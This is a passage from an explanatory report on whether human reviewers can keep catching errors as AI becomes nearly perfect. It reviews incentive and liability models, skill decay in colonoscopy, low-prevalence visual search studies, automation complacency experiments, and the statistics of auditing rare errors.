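These incentive models assume that reviewers weigh their own pay against their own effort. Many doctors, translators and engineers also care about doing the work properly, but whether that keeps them checking depends on what they care about. A reviewer who wants to prevent harm has less reason to check as errors become rarer, just like one who is paid for accuracy. At an error rate of 1%, the $2 check prevents one error in 125 outputs, so it feels worthwhile only if preventing an error is worth at least $250 to the reviewer. At 0.1%, it would have to be worth $2,500. But a reviewer who refuses to sign anything unread will keep reading at any error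 rate.

The contracting models do not establish the Wharton summary's claim that professional norms alone cannot sustain attention when AI rarely fails, though the claim may be true. Fahn and colleagues allow for intrinsic motivation only as one possible source of the minimum effort that workers supply without a bonus. If professional duty already leads workers to check carefully, the employer does not need to pay a bonus for it.

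Liability changes the result more directly. Yin and colleagues assume that payments to a reviewer can never be negative. Suppose instead that the reviewer pays $250 for each error that gets through. At an error rate of 1%, a reviewer who skips the check expects to pay $2.50 per output, while one who does it expects to pay 50 cents. The $2 difference covers the effort of checking. The employer needs to offer only $2.50 per output and gets 50 cents of that back on average. The employer's cost no longer rises steeply as the AI improves, but the penalty must still increase, to $2,500 at an error rate of 0.1%. The penalty eventually exceeds what an individual can pay, and it deters nobody if the error is never discovered.

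Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, describes how liability can also signal skill. When AI makes everyone's work look excellent, clients can't tell which professionals could still catch the AI's mistakes. Skilled professionals expect to pay compensation less often, so they can afford to promise more of it than unskilled competitors can. Bauer, who runs a compliance advisory firm, shows that the law limits this signal, for instance where courts refuse to enforce compensation they regard as a penalty.

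### How much practice keeps a skill alive

Reviewers who want to check carefully still need the ability to recognise an error. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, model how that ability changes when a worker shares a task with an AI that usually does it better. Let π be the probability that the AI fails and h the worker's engagement, meaning the share of the workflow that goes through the worker. Engagement includes close review as well as doing the work by hand. Two processes change the worker's skill, both in proportion to the gap between the worker and the AI:

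- Skill erodes at the rate γ(1 − h)(1 − π), when the AI works and the person is not involved.
- Skill grows at the rate φhπ(1 − π), when an engaged person works with an AI that mostly succeeds but sometimes fails.

The constants γ and φ set the speed of forgetting and learning. Skill stays level when the two rates are equal, which happens at

h_min = γ/(φπ + γ).

In one illustration, Singh and colleagues set γ = 0.3 and φ = 0.5. A worker whose AI fails 10% of the time then needs an engagement of about 86% to maintain their skill, rising to about 98% if the AI fails 1% of the time and 99.8% if it fails 0.1% of the time. A worker with near-perfect AI would therefore have to stay involved in almost everything, which removes most of the reason for using the AI. Bauer's estimates for actual occupations, which also use different rates of learning and forgetting, are 75% for software development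 (30% failure rate) and 92% for radiology (10% failure rate).

The employer has the opposite incentive. In the single-firm version of the model, as AI becomes more reliable, the firm expects to need a human fallback less often, so it reduces engagement or leaves it unchanged. Competition for workers can change this, because people may prefer an employer that helps them build skills.

The rise in h_min depends heavily on the assumption that people learn from the AI's failures. In the formula, a worker who handles every case learns almost nothing if the AI hardly ever fails. Singh and colleagues also consider a version in which people learn by working alongside a correctly functioning AI. The learning rate is then φh(1 − π), and the required engagement is γ/(φ + γ), or 37.5% with the same constants, however reliable the AI is. A translator who still translates a third of her texts from scratch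 probably learns something from them even if the machine would have made no mistakes. The formula is a hypothesis about how people learn, and neither version is an established minimum for any profession.

Gan and Gan (2026) raise a similar worry with a different model in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*. An organisation checks work with both human experts and an automated checker, and the experts' skills fade if it doesn't maintain them. Human skill adds less when the checker is better, so the organisation invests less in maintaining that skill. It knows that skills will fade and accepts the risk, so the result doesn't depend on complacency. In a numerical illustration, replacing a weak checker with a very good one raises the share of errors detected from 86.8% to 99.3% while the checker works. When the checker first fails, people detect only 21.5% of errors, compared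 with 75.0% in the organisation with the weak checker. The gap shrinks to 6 percentage points within ten periods as people practise again.

### What happened after AI exposure in colonoscopy

The best-known evidence that real experts lose skill after working with AI comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can develop into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

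The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

This was an observational before-and-after comparison, so AI exposure may not have caused the fall. The later patients were slightly younger and more often male. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* lists changes over time, differences in the mix of cases and seasonal variation as other possible explanations. If the AI was responsible, the doctors may have lost skill or may only have searched less hard without it. In a published letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggested that doctors who use AI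 redirect their attention to other parts of the examination. In their reply, members of the original team described the study as hypothesis-generating.

A later Norwegian study did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. The odds of finding one afterwards were 0.93 times those before (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), without adjustment for differences between patients. This interval is consistent with a modest decline, but not with one as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69. However, the Polish figure was adjusted, and the two studies counted different growths. The experienced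 doctors' results did not improve while they used the AI, so they may never have relied on it much.

Neither study varied how often the AI failed, so neither tests the formula for h_min. Both measured how well doctors find growths without AI, not how well they catch the AI's mistakes. They therefore do not show whether a more reliable AI damages the skills of the people who check it more than a less reliable one does.

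Some regulators require practice whether or not employers find it profitable. Gan and Gan cite American rules that require an airline pilot to have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. A nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active licence, and must also pass an operating test every year.

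## Laboratory searches for rare targets

In theory, a sensible reviewer misses a larger share of errors as errors become rarer. Psychologists have tested this on people, though mostly with pictures rather than AI output. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, showed volunteers overlapping, semi-transparent photographs of objects on a noisy background, roughly like an X-ray of a packed bag. The volunteers had to say whether one of the objects was a tool. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In a longer test of 4,000 searches at 1% prevalence, the miss rate was 41%.

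Another of their experiments mixed common and rare kinds of target, so that about half of the displays contained a target. People missed 11% of the targets that appeared in 44% of displays, 25% of those that appeared in 10%, and 52% of those that appeared in 1%. They often missed the rarest kind even though they found other targets regularly. The same could happen with an AI that is wrong fairly often. If 5% of a system's outputs contain a clumsy phrase and 0.05% contain a wrong drug dose, its reviewers will have plenty of errors to find but may still miss most of the wrong doses.

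### Targets rarer than one in a thousand

Few experiments use targets much rarer than 1%, because a volunteer would have to search thousands of displays to see a handful of them. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, avoided this problem by using data from Airport Scanner, a phone game whose players search simulated X-rays of carry-on bags for illegal items. The data covered about 200 million trials and 78 kinds of illegal item, according to *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, a report by the Association for Psychological Science (APS). Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of the items from the 30 kinds that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

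The detection rate closely followed the logarithm of an item's frequency (adjusted R² = 0.92). On a logarithmic curve, each tenfold drop in frequency lowers detection by about the same number of percentage points, so a drop from 1% to 0.1% reduces it about as much as a drop from 10% to 1%. The curve can't continue indefinitely, because detection can't fall below 0%.

These are the most relevant laboratory figures for near-perfect AI, but they come from people playing a game. The item frequencies were part of the game, and the researchers did not assign them at random. Players may have missed an item because they hadn't seen it often enough to learn what it looked like, rather than because they no longer expected it, and reviewers of AI could have both problems.

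### Why searchers miss rare targets

Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) argued in *Varying target prevalence reveals two, dissociable decision criteria in visual search* that rarity affects two separate decisions. When targets are rare, people require an object to look more like a target before they report it, and they spend less time looking before they answer "absent".

A more mundane explanation is that searchers see the target but press the wrong key. Someone who has answered "absent" fifty times in a row may do so again before the target has fully registered. Fleck and Mitroff tested this in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007). They had 20 young adults look for a tool in displays of up to 18 objects, and let half of them press a key to reverse the answer they had just given. Participants without this key missed 10% of tools at 50% prevalence, 19% at 10% prevalence and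 31% at 2% prevalence. Those with it missed 4%, 10% and 10%. Before their corrections, they had missed 8%, 19% and 27%, much like the other group.

Later experiments have not supported the idea that such slips explain the whole effect. In the earlier study, only ten people had the correction key, and each saw 20 tools in the 2% condition, so the study could easily have failed to detect a real rise from 4% to 10%. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, report that neither they nor another team could replicate the result. Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, tested the idea with dashboard-camera clips lasting a third of a second, some of which showed a hazard such as a pedestrian in the road. Even when people could change their answers, they missed more hazards at 4% prevalence than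 at 50%.

Slips are most likely in fast, repetitive work. Fleck and Mitroff note that their participants took less than three seconds per display on average, while a radiologist typically spends 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray. A person clicking through an AI agent's approval requests one after another works more like the participants than like the radiologist.

The results of the group without the correction key also show how the criterion changes. The last three columns of the table come from applying the signal detection formulas to the group's average rates. The ideal searcher has the same sensitivity as the participants and considers a miss and a false alarm equally bad.

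| Tool prevalence | Tools missed | False alarms | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) | Tools an ideal searcher would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 0.6 | 3% |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 1.0 | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 1.4 | 20% |

Sensitivity stays the same while the criterion becomes stricter. Between the top and bottom rows, the miss rate rises by 21 percentage points for the participants and by 17 for the ideal searcher, who makes as few mistakes as possible. Most of the participants' increase is therefore what minimizing mistakes requires. The participants were stricter than the ideal searcher at every prevalence, even though Fleck and Mitroff had told them it was imperative not to miss a tool. Sensitivity would probably match less closely between rows in a larger study, since the false-alarm rate in the bottom row comes from only about six key presses.

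There is also good evidence that people stop looking too soon. The review *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes searchers who looked at fewer objects in each display as targets became rarer. Peltier and Becker had 141 students look for a letter T in displays of 24 items. When only 10% of displays contained a T, the students who spent longer on displays without one did much better (a correlation of 0.79 between search time and hits minus false alarms). In an earlier study that Peltier and Becker cite, 3 of 40 people found none of the rare targets and 8 found all of them.

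But stopping early would also reduce sensitivity, because a searcher can't recognise an object she never looks at. Suppose she recognises 95% of the targets she looks at and mistakes a harmless object for a target 0.2% of the time. If she inspects all 20 objects in a display, her d′ is about 3.4 and her criterion is close to zero. If she always stops after ten, she finds about half of the targets, her d′ falls to about 2.0 and her criterion rises to about 1. Experiments that compare common and rare targets generally find the change in criterion without a clear loss of sensitivity, so stopping early in this crude way can't be the main cause. Fleck and Mitroff report that miss rates also stayed fairly high when Wolfe's team tried to slow people down by penalising very fast answers.

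People miss some targets even when they are common and easy to see. Li, Hulleman and Wolfe, in *Errors in visual search*, note that people typically miss 5% to 10% of clearly visible letters in simple searches. They showed each display twice, with a target in half the displays, and found that missing a clearly visible letter the first time did not predict missing it the second time. With faint letters on a noisy background, people missed some of the same targets twice. A second look can therefore catch an error missed through a random lapse, but it helps less when the error is hard to see. The experiment doesn't show which kind of miss increases when targets become rare.

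### The 2026 meta-analysis

In July 2026, Caruso and colleagues published a meta-analysis of the low-prevalence effect that combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each comparison was between a condition where targets appeared in 40% to 60% of displays and one where they appeared in 1% to 30%. The analysis measured the difference between conditions in standard deviations, using Hedges' g.

The criterion was 1.80 standard deviations more conservative when targets were rare (g = −1.80, 95% confidence interval −2.14 to −1.46). Sensitivity did not change reliably (g = 0.13, interval −0.11 to 0.37). The direction of the criterion shift is much more certain than its size, because Caruso and colleagues expect a new study to find a shift anywhere from 0.1 to 3.5 standard deviations.

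They found no reliable difference between kinds of image, between short and long time limits, or between novices and professionals. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) found the effect outside the laboratory too, among radiologists working in their own clinic.

The true average shift may be smaller than 1.80. Small studies tended to report larger shifts than big ones, which would happen if small studies with weak results had gone unpublished. Caruso and colleagues think differences between the experiments are a more likely explanation, and they doubt unpublished results could overturn the finding. They also had usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified. On the other hand, when a study tested the same people in both conditions but did not report how their scores correlated, Caruso and colleagues used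 a calculation that understates the effect.

The bigger problem for anyone interested in near-perfect AI is that the analysis excluded prevalences below 1%, and most of its low-prevalence conditions were between 2% and 5%. An AI that is right in more than 99% of cases makes errors less than 1% of the time, so the analysis doesn't cover error rates that low.

Predictions for lower rates depend heavily on which curve is used to extend the laboratory results. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift grew by about 0.054 standard deviations for each additional percentage point between the two prevalence levels. If this linear trend continued, a drop from 1% to 0.1% would add only about 0.05 standard deviations, and reviewers' behaviour would hardly change. The logarithmic curve from Airport Scanner implies another large fall in detection. Signal detection theory also supports a logarithmic curve,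 because the best criterion depends on ln[(1 − p)/p], where p is the prevalence. The straight line probably fits only because the experiments cover such a narrow range, so it is a poor guide to behaviour at 0.1%.

### How feedback changes the effect

In many of these experiments, people get feedback after every answer on whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shift was about 0.97 standard deviations larger with such feedback than with no feedback (interval 0.08 to 1.86), probably because people learn that targets are rare when a long series of their "absent" answers is confirmed as correct. Feedback summaries at the end of a block of trials made no reliable difference, but all the data on them came from one publication.

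In experiments with road hazards, people who received feedback after every clip missed hazards more than twice as often at 4% prevalence as at 50%. Kosovicheva and colleagues found that the effect depended on this feedback. Showing people only their overall accuracy every 60 clips did not produce it.

Studies of medical images have found similar results. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, asked experts and novices to tell cancerous blood cells from normal ones. Both groups became more conservative when cancerous cells were rare and they received feedback. According to Caruso and colleagues' summary, neither group's criterion changed significantly without feedback. *How one block of trials influences the next* (2022) describes a large online study of skin lesions in which low prevalence again made people more conservative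 only when they had feedback. People who had just seen rare targets with feedback also remained more conservative in the next block of trials.

Without feedback, rarity can have the opposite effect. In 2018, Levari and colleagues asked people to judge, one at a time, dots whose colours ranged from blue to purple. When blue dots became rare, people began to call some purplish dots blue. The same happened when people judged whether faces were threatening or whether proposed experiments were unethical. The researchers called this tendency to widen a category as its members become rarer "prevalence-induced concept change".

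Lyu and colleagues reported in 2021 that feedback largely determines which effect appears. Without feedback, people may notice that they keep saying "purple" and wonder whether they are missing some blue dots. When people are told the right answer each time, they learn that blue dots really are rare. People are more likely to widen a category when they classify one ambiguous item at a time. In searches, removing feedback usually weakens or eliminates the conservative shift without reversing it.

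### What reviewers of AI learn about their mistakes

Most people who check AI output don't learn what they missed. A translator who overlooks a wrong word usually hears about it only if a client complains, and an airport screener almost never learns of a missed item. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security professionals checking for fake IDs, points out that if anyone knew the correct answer in every case, no human screener would be needed. Experiments that give feedback after every trial therefore probably exaggerate how conservative such reviewers become.

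Feedback exaggerates the shift but does not account for all of it. If the average shift is 1.80 standard deviations and feedback adds about 0.97, searches without feedback must produce a shift of roughly 0.8 or more. Fleck and Mitroff gave no feedback, and the miss rate in their uncorrected group still tripled.

People can also learn that errors are rare by being told, without feedback. Fleck and Mitroff told participants before every 200 displays whether tools would be common or rare, much as a company might tell its reviewers that an AI is 99% accurate. But Kosovicheva and colleagues also told their participants when hazards would be rare, and the effect still depended on feedback. It is therefore unclear whether telling reviewers how accurate an AI is would be enough to make them more conservative.

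Reviewers of AI also tend to get lopsided feedback. A colleague may correct a reviewer who objects to a correct sentence, but often nobody says anything when a reviewer accepts a wrong one. Hearing only about false alarms should make reviewers more reluctant to object, perhaps more so than the balanced feedback in most experiments does. Kosovicheva and colleagues tested the opposite kind of one-sided feedback, telling people only about the hazards they had missed.

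If reviewers get no feedback, they may start to count more things as errors. An editor who finds nothing wrong in a hundred machine-written paragraphs might begin to correct phrasing that she would have accepted in a worse text. That would catch a few more borderline errors but could make the review less useful overall. Suppose an AI is wrong in 1% of cases, and its reviewer catches 70% of the errors and objects to 0.5% of correct outputs. About 59% of the objections are justified. If counting more things as errors raises the two rates to 80% and 2%, only about 29% of the objections are justified.

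Which of these happens probably depends on the job. A programmer whose tests fail a minute after she approves a change gets fast feedback on some of her misses, while someone who approves meeting summaries may never get any. The laboratory research gives good reason to expect that rarity will affect both, but it does not establish that they will change in the same direction.

### Searching an image and judging a text

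Most of these experiments ask people to find something whose appearance they know, such as a tool in a cluttered display, which most people recognise once they look straight at it. A reviewer of AI output is often looking for an error that has no particular appearance. A false statement in a legal brief looks like a true one, so the reader has to know or find out which it is.

The laboratory research applies most directly to AI errors that are visible on the page, such as a misspelt name, a missing "not" or a figure that differs from the one in the source document. Li and colleagues give typos as an example of something people look at but fail to report. Looking for these errors is close to a visual search, so rarity may well have a similar effect.

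*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) describes a way of classifying misses that also works for text. Eye-tracking studies distinguish between targets that radiologists never looked at, looked at only briefly, or examined but didn't report. The three kinds of miss are traditionally thought to be about equally common. A contract reviewer can similarly skip a clause, read it without noticing the problem, or notice something odd and decide it is acceptable. Reading every word prevents only the first kind of miss.

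Deciding when to stop is also different for someone searching a bag and someone reviewing an argument. A bag contains a limited number of objects, and the searcher can look at all of them. A reviewer can read an entire argument and still not know whether one of its premises is true. She then has to decide whether to look it up and how far to trust what she finds. If errors are rare, she may stop after a quick plausibility check. This resembles giving up a search early, but her reading time wouldn't reveal it, because the checking she skipped would have come after the reading.

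Reviewing text also has advantages over searching for targets in the laboratory, where people typically have a few seconds and can rely only on their eyes. The text stays available while a reviewer checks it, and she can often reread a passage, consult a source or run a program. But she has less reason to do any of this if the last 500 results were correct.

Checking identity documents falls between searching and judging, because the screener knows where to look but has to decide whether the photograph matches the person. *You shall not pass*, which combined three levels of prevalence with three levels of feedback, also found evidence of a criterion shift in this task. The low-prevalence effect therefore also occurs outside cluttered displays. But comparing two faces is a quick judgement about appearance, and none of the experiments described here varied how often texts contained factual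 mistakes or arguments contained flaws.

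## Experiments with automation that fails once or twice, and how far they extrapolate

In the experiments on rare targets, people searched without help. Other psychologists have studied people who watch an automatic system do the work and have to notice when it fails, which is closer to reviewing AI. In a few of these experiments the system fails only once or twice in a session, which makes them the nearest laboratory equivalent to reviewing near-perfect AI.

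### One or two failures in a session

Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues (2023), in *Near-Perfect Automation*, had 73 people oversee three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made two mistakes, one miss and one false alarm. Only 34% of participants identified the miss, while 67% identified the false alarm.

A false alarm gives the person something to look at. *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019) reports an earlier experiment in which 96 participants also overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. Reviewers of AI output probably face a similar difference. They can look up an invented court case cited in a legal brief, but nothing on the page points to a relevant case that the AI left out.

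In the 2023 experiment, participants who overlooked the failures came to trust the automation more, since as far as they knew it had made no mistakes. Those who noticed the failures trusted it less, and they looked at the central sensor feed longer and more often. It's unclear how much the extra looking helped them find the failures, because people may also look more once they have noticed that something is wrong.

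Since at least the 1960s, researchers have studied how well people notice automation failures. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported what they called the first empirical evidence that complacency affects performance. They had 40 people steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while automation watched for malfunctions. After about 20 minutes, participants whose automation had constant reliability, whether high or low, were much worse at detecting its failures than those whose automation alternated between the two. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very well regardless of the automation's reliability. Molloy and Parasuraman's *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996) tested a single failure in a 30-minute session. Among people who also had to steer and manage fuel,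 more noticed the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. The 1993 experiment compared steady with changing reliability, so it doesn't by itself show that detection falls as reliability rises, although these experiments encouraged the idea that people would miss even more of the failures of a nearly perfect system.

*Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) tested the effect of reliability more directly. Participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays for failures. As reliability rose, they trusted the system more and monitored it less well. Their monitoring also got worse as they gained experience with the system and when the displays were more demanding. The dissertation behind this work, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity* (Bailey,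 2004), also found that people who reported trusting automation more and using it more often were worse monitors overall.

People's expectations of automation matter even when they have all seen it perform the same way. Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting a Single Automation Failure*, gave participants a simulated air traffic control task with automation that detected and resolved conflicts between aircraft but missed one. Participants detected this failure better when the instructions had led them to expect low reliability. What a company tells its reviewers about an AI's accuracy could therefore affect how well they check it, which the search experiments left unclear. The automation also reduced participants' workload, but they didn't do their other tasks any better. Employers may therefore be wrong to expect reviewers to spend the time they save on closer checking.

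Studies disagree on whether people miss more failures when they watch a machine than when they do the work by hand. Gawron (2019), in *Is Something Wrong?*, reviews the research and calls it "both sparse and contradictory". In one comparison, people detected 70% of engine malfunctions when they did the monitoring task manually and less than 40% when automation did it. But in a 1977 study of 15 professional pilots landing a simulator, the only failures that went unnoticed were on an axis the pilot was controlling by hand. One proposed explanation is that manual control helps if it lets the operator feel that something has changed, and otherwise just uses up attention. Likewise, a translator who misses problems in a machine's draft might have missed some of the same problems while busy writing her own.

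### Drivers who saw the obstacle and still hit it

People supervising automation can look directly at a hazard and still fail to avoid it. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments in which 106 drivers supervised a highly reliable automated car. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, and the driver had to intervene. Of 76 drivers, 21 (28%) crashed with their eyes on the object. Reminders to supervise kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but neither these reminders nor explicit instructions about the system's limits prevented the crashes.

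Victor and colleagues conclude that the drivers' expectations were at fault. The drivers saw the object but did not understand that they had to act. Some may also have thought a garbage bag wasn't worth swerving for, which would make the 28% a poor guide to how many drivers would hit something dangerous. In a driving-simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers began their first manoeuvre later with supervised automation than in ordinary driving, and had less time left before a collision.

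A reviewer can make the same mistake with a document by reading an odd sentence and assuming the AI had a good reason for it. In that case, software that records whether reviewers opened every page, or even where they looked, would not show whether they had checked anything.

### Why rare errors are so hard to study

None of these experiments measured how the share of errors people catch changes when the error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%. At 0.1%, a participant has to review about 20,000 outputs to encounter 20 errors. At one minute per output, that takes 333 hours, or more than eight full-time weeks. Even then, if the participant catches 10 of the 20 errors, the 95% margin of error is about 22 percentage points in either direction.

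One-failure experiments avoid this problem by testing many people once, so each person provides a single yes-or-no result. With 73 people, the 34% figure has a margin of error of about 11 points, so the true share for similar people could plausibly be between 23% and 45%. Comparing two groups takes far more people. A researcher would need nearly 400 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop from 50% to 40%.

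Testing each person only once also leaves the result ambiguous. If 34% of people notice a failure, everyone may have had a 34% chance of noticing it, or about a third of people may always notice such failures while the rest never do. In the first case, a second, independent look by the same person would raise detection to 56%. In the other case, it would not help, and the organisation should instead choose its reviewers more carefully.

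Making the system fail more often yields more data but changes what the experiment measures. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, a study of automated cars that fail without warning, explains that reliable estimates require several repetitions of the same conditions. But drivers who repeatedly face the same few failures may become highly practised at handling them.

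Failures in these experiments are also more frequent than "near-perfect" suggests. Two failures in 40 minutes is one every 20 minutes, which is how often a reviewer reading one output a minute would come across an error if the AI were 95% accurate. At 99.9% accuracy, she would come across one about every 17 hours of reading.

### The rule of three

How much does a long run without errors reveal about a system? If its error rate is p and errors are independent, the chance that n cases contain no error is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This falls to 5% when np is about 3. So if someone checks n cases and finds no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below

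3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show that an AI is wrong in fewer than 0.1% of cases, an organisation has to check about 3,000 cases and find no errors. The same calculation gives the 352 drafts in the audit mentioned earlier, which had a threshold of 0.85%. An AI that only just meets the 0.1% standard has a 95% chance of making at least one error in 3,000 cases and so failing the test. Even an AI with a true error rate of 0.01% will fail about a quarter of the time.

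The rule also assumes that the auditors catch every error. If they catch only half, finding no errors in 3,000 cases shows only that the error rate is below 0.2%. An organisation therefore needs to audit with a more reliable method, such as comparing every figure with its source, rather than the same kind of quick review whose quality it doubts.

A reviewer's record can be just as misleading, because someone who catches all 20 errors in a test could still have a true miss rate of up to 14%.

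Participants in one-failure experiments have even less evidence of how reliable the system is. If a system makes one decision a minute, half an hour without a mistake rules out only error rates above about 10%. Participants therefore can't have learned from experience that the system was right 99.9% of the time. They may have believed it because of their instructions, or because a short run without errors was enough to convince them. In real work, reviewers may see thousands of correct outputs, which justify much more confidence.

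### Three possible curves below 1%

The share of errors that reviewers catch could keep falling, level off or rise again as the error rate drops below 1%. The table uses invented figures to show what each possibility would mean for a million outputs. It assumes that a reviewer catches half of all errors when the error rate is 1%. In the first row, that share drops by 20 percentage points for every tenfold fall in the error rate, and in the last row it rises by the same amount.

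| | Share caught at 0.1% | Errors that escape, out of 1,000 | Share caught at 0.01% | Errors that escape, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Continued decline** | 30% | 700 | 10% | 90 |
| **Plateau** | 50% | 500 | 50% | 50 |
| **Recovery** | 70% | 300 | 90% | 10 |

At an error rate of 1%, 5,000 errors would escape, so the better AI leaves far fewer errors in all three cases. The choice of curve matters more for deciding whether to keep the reviewers, because at 0.01% a million reviews would remove 10, 50 or 90 errors, depending on the curve.

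Continued decline has the most support. The results from Airport Scanner follow such a curve well below 1%, and Bailey and Scerbo found worse monitoring at higher reliability. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment in which people detected more failures when reliability was lower, though still fewer than when working manually. Continued decline also fits the models of monitoring summarised in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, in which people look at something less when they expect to gain less from it. But the automation experiments mostly involved systems that failed much more often than near-perfect AI, and the Airport Scanner players had no automation to check.

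Claims about even rarer failures go beyond what anyone could measure directly in a single operator. According to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, operators of systems that fail once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the possibility of errors and trust the system too much. Someone who worked 2,000 hours a year with such a system would wait an average of 5,000 years for a failure.

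The 2019 experiment by Foroughi and colleagues seems to support a plateau. Participants monitored three automated displays that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable, and they detected failures about equally well on each. However, they watched all three displays at once and divided their attention almost equally among them. The researchers think people form a single level of trust in the whole system, which would explain why the most reliable display got about as much attention as the least reliable one. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when the whole system becomes more reliable.

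There are better reasons to expect a plateau in some jobs. Under the signal detection model, rarity hardly matters if a reviewer looks up every citation or if an error is unmistakable. The linear trend in the meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues would also imply a near-plateau below 1%, but it is probably a poor guide in that range.

The argument for recovery is that an error might stand out because everything around it is correct. Gawron describes a 1968 experiment in which pilots missed 5 of 216 autopilot failures that made the aircraft drift, but 39 of 216 in which the autopilot simply stopped working. Conspicuousness made a large difference, but both kinds of failure were equally common, so the experiment doesn't show that rarity makes a failure conspicuous. A wrong date in a report looks much like a correct one, even to a reader who has seen 10,000 correct ones. More than a quarter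 of the drivers on the test track hit an obstacle that was unexpected but plainly visible.

Foroughi and colleagues found that people trusted the automation less after noticing a failure, so a reviewer who has just caught a serious error may read more carefully for a while. But reviewers will get fewer of these reminders as errors become rarer.

A large enough experiment could distinguish the curves at an error rate of 0.1%. Estimating the share of errors caught to within 10 percentage points takes almost 100 errors, and therefore nearly 100,000 outputs. At a minute per output, 100 people could review them in two working days each, which would be expensive but possible. The experiment would not show what happens after months on the job, because each participant would encounter only about one error.

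### Reviewing AI output compared with watching a machine

Finished AI output doesn't change while someone checks it, so an editor can give a paragraph her full attention and return to it later. Someone who monitors a flight has to notice a failure while it is happening, often while doing something else. Parasuraman and colleagues found that detection was excellent when monitoring was the only task, which suggests that full attention could help reviewers a great deal. But many reviewers also have other work to do.

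The disadvantage of static output is that its errors, such as a wrong figure in finished text, don't become more obvious with time. When a machine fails, the consequences often reveal the failure sooner or later. In another simulator experiment that Gawron describes, 24 pilots took at most 5 seconds to recognise or respond to a runaway roll, but between 13 seconds and more than 4 minutes for an instrument that slowly drifted. A reviewer of static output may also have no alarm, and pilots in the 1968 experiment missed fewer failures when they had a caution light. An AI system may mark some of its outputs as uncertain, but the reviewer still has to find the errors in the rest.

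Many reviewers of AI are experts, unlike the volunteers in most laboratory studies. Expertise seems to help but not to solve the problem. In the engine-monitoring research, pilots detected less than 60% of the failures under automation, while the other group detected less than 40%. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites studies that observed complacency in both experts and novices. *Understanding Is Key*, a study of rail signallers using a real automated system at work, only partly reproduced the laboratory findings. How often the signallers intervened depended mainly on how well they understood the automation, and less on how reliable or competent they thought it was. Those who understood the system better and had more faith in it were more content to let it run unmonitored. This may be sensible, since someone who knows a system well also knows when it can be left alone. The frequency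 of interventions also doesn't measure how many failures people miss.

The experiments are also much shorter than real use. A session lasts about half an hour, and even Bailey and Scerbo's participants completed only three, while real reviewers may use the same AI for months. If monitoring continues to get worse with experience, as it did over those three sessions, real reviewers will do worse than short experiments suggest. But over months, reviewers can also learn where an AI tends to go wrong, which a participant who sees only one failure can't do. The experiments don't show which effect is stronger.

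### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

Accidents can show what happens after much longer exposure to automation. On June 10, 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty, carrying 1,509 people, ran aground near Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what went wrong in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

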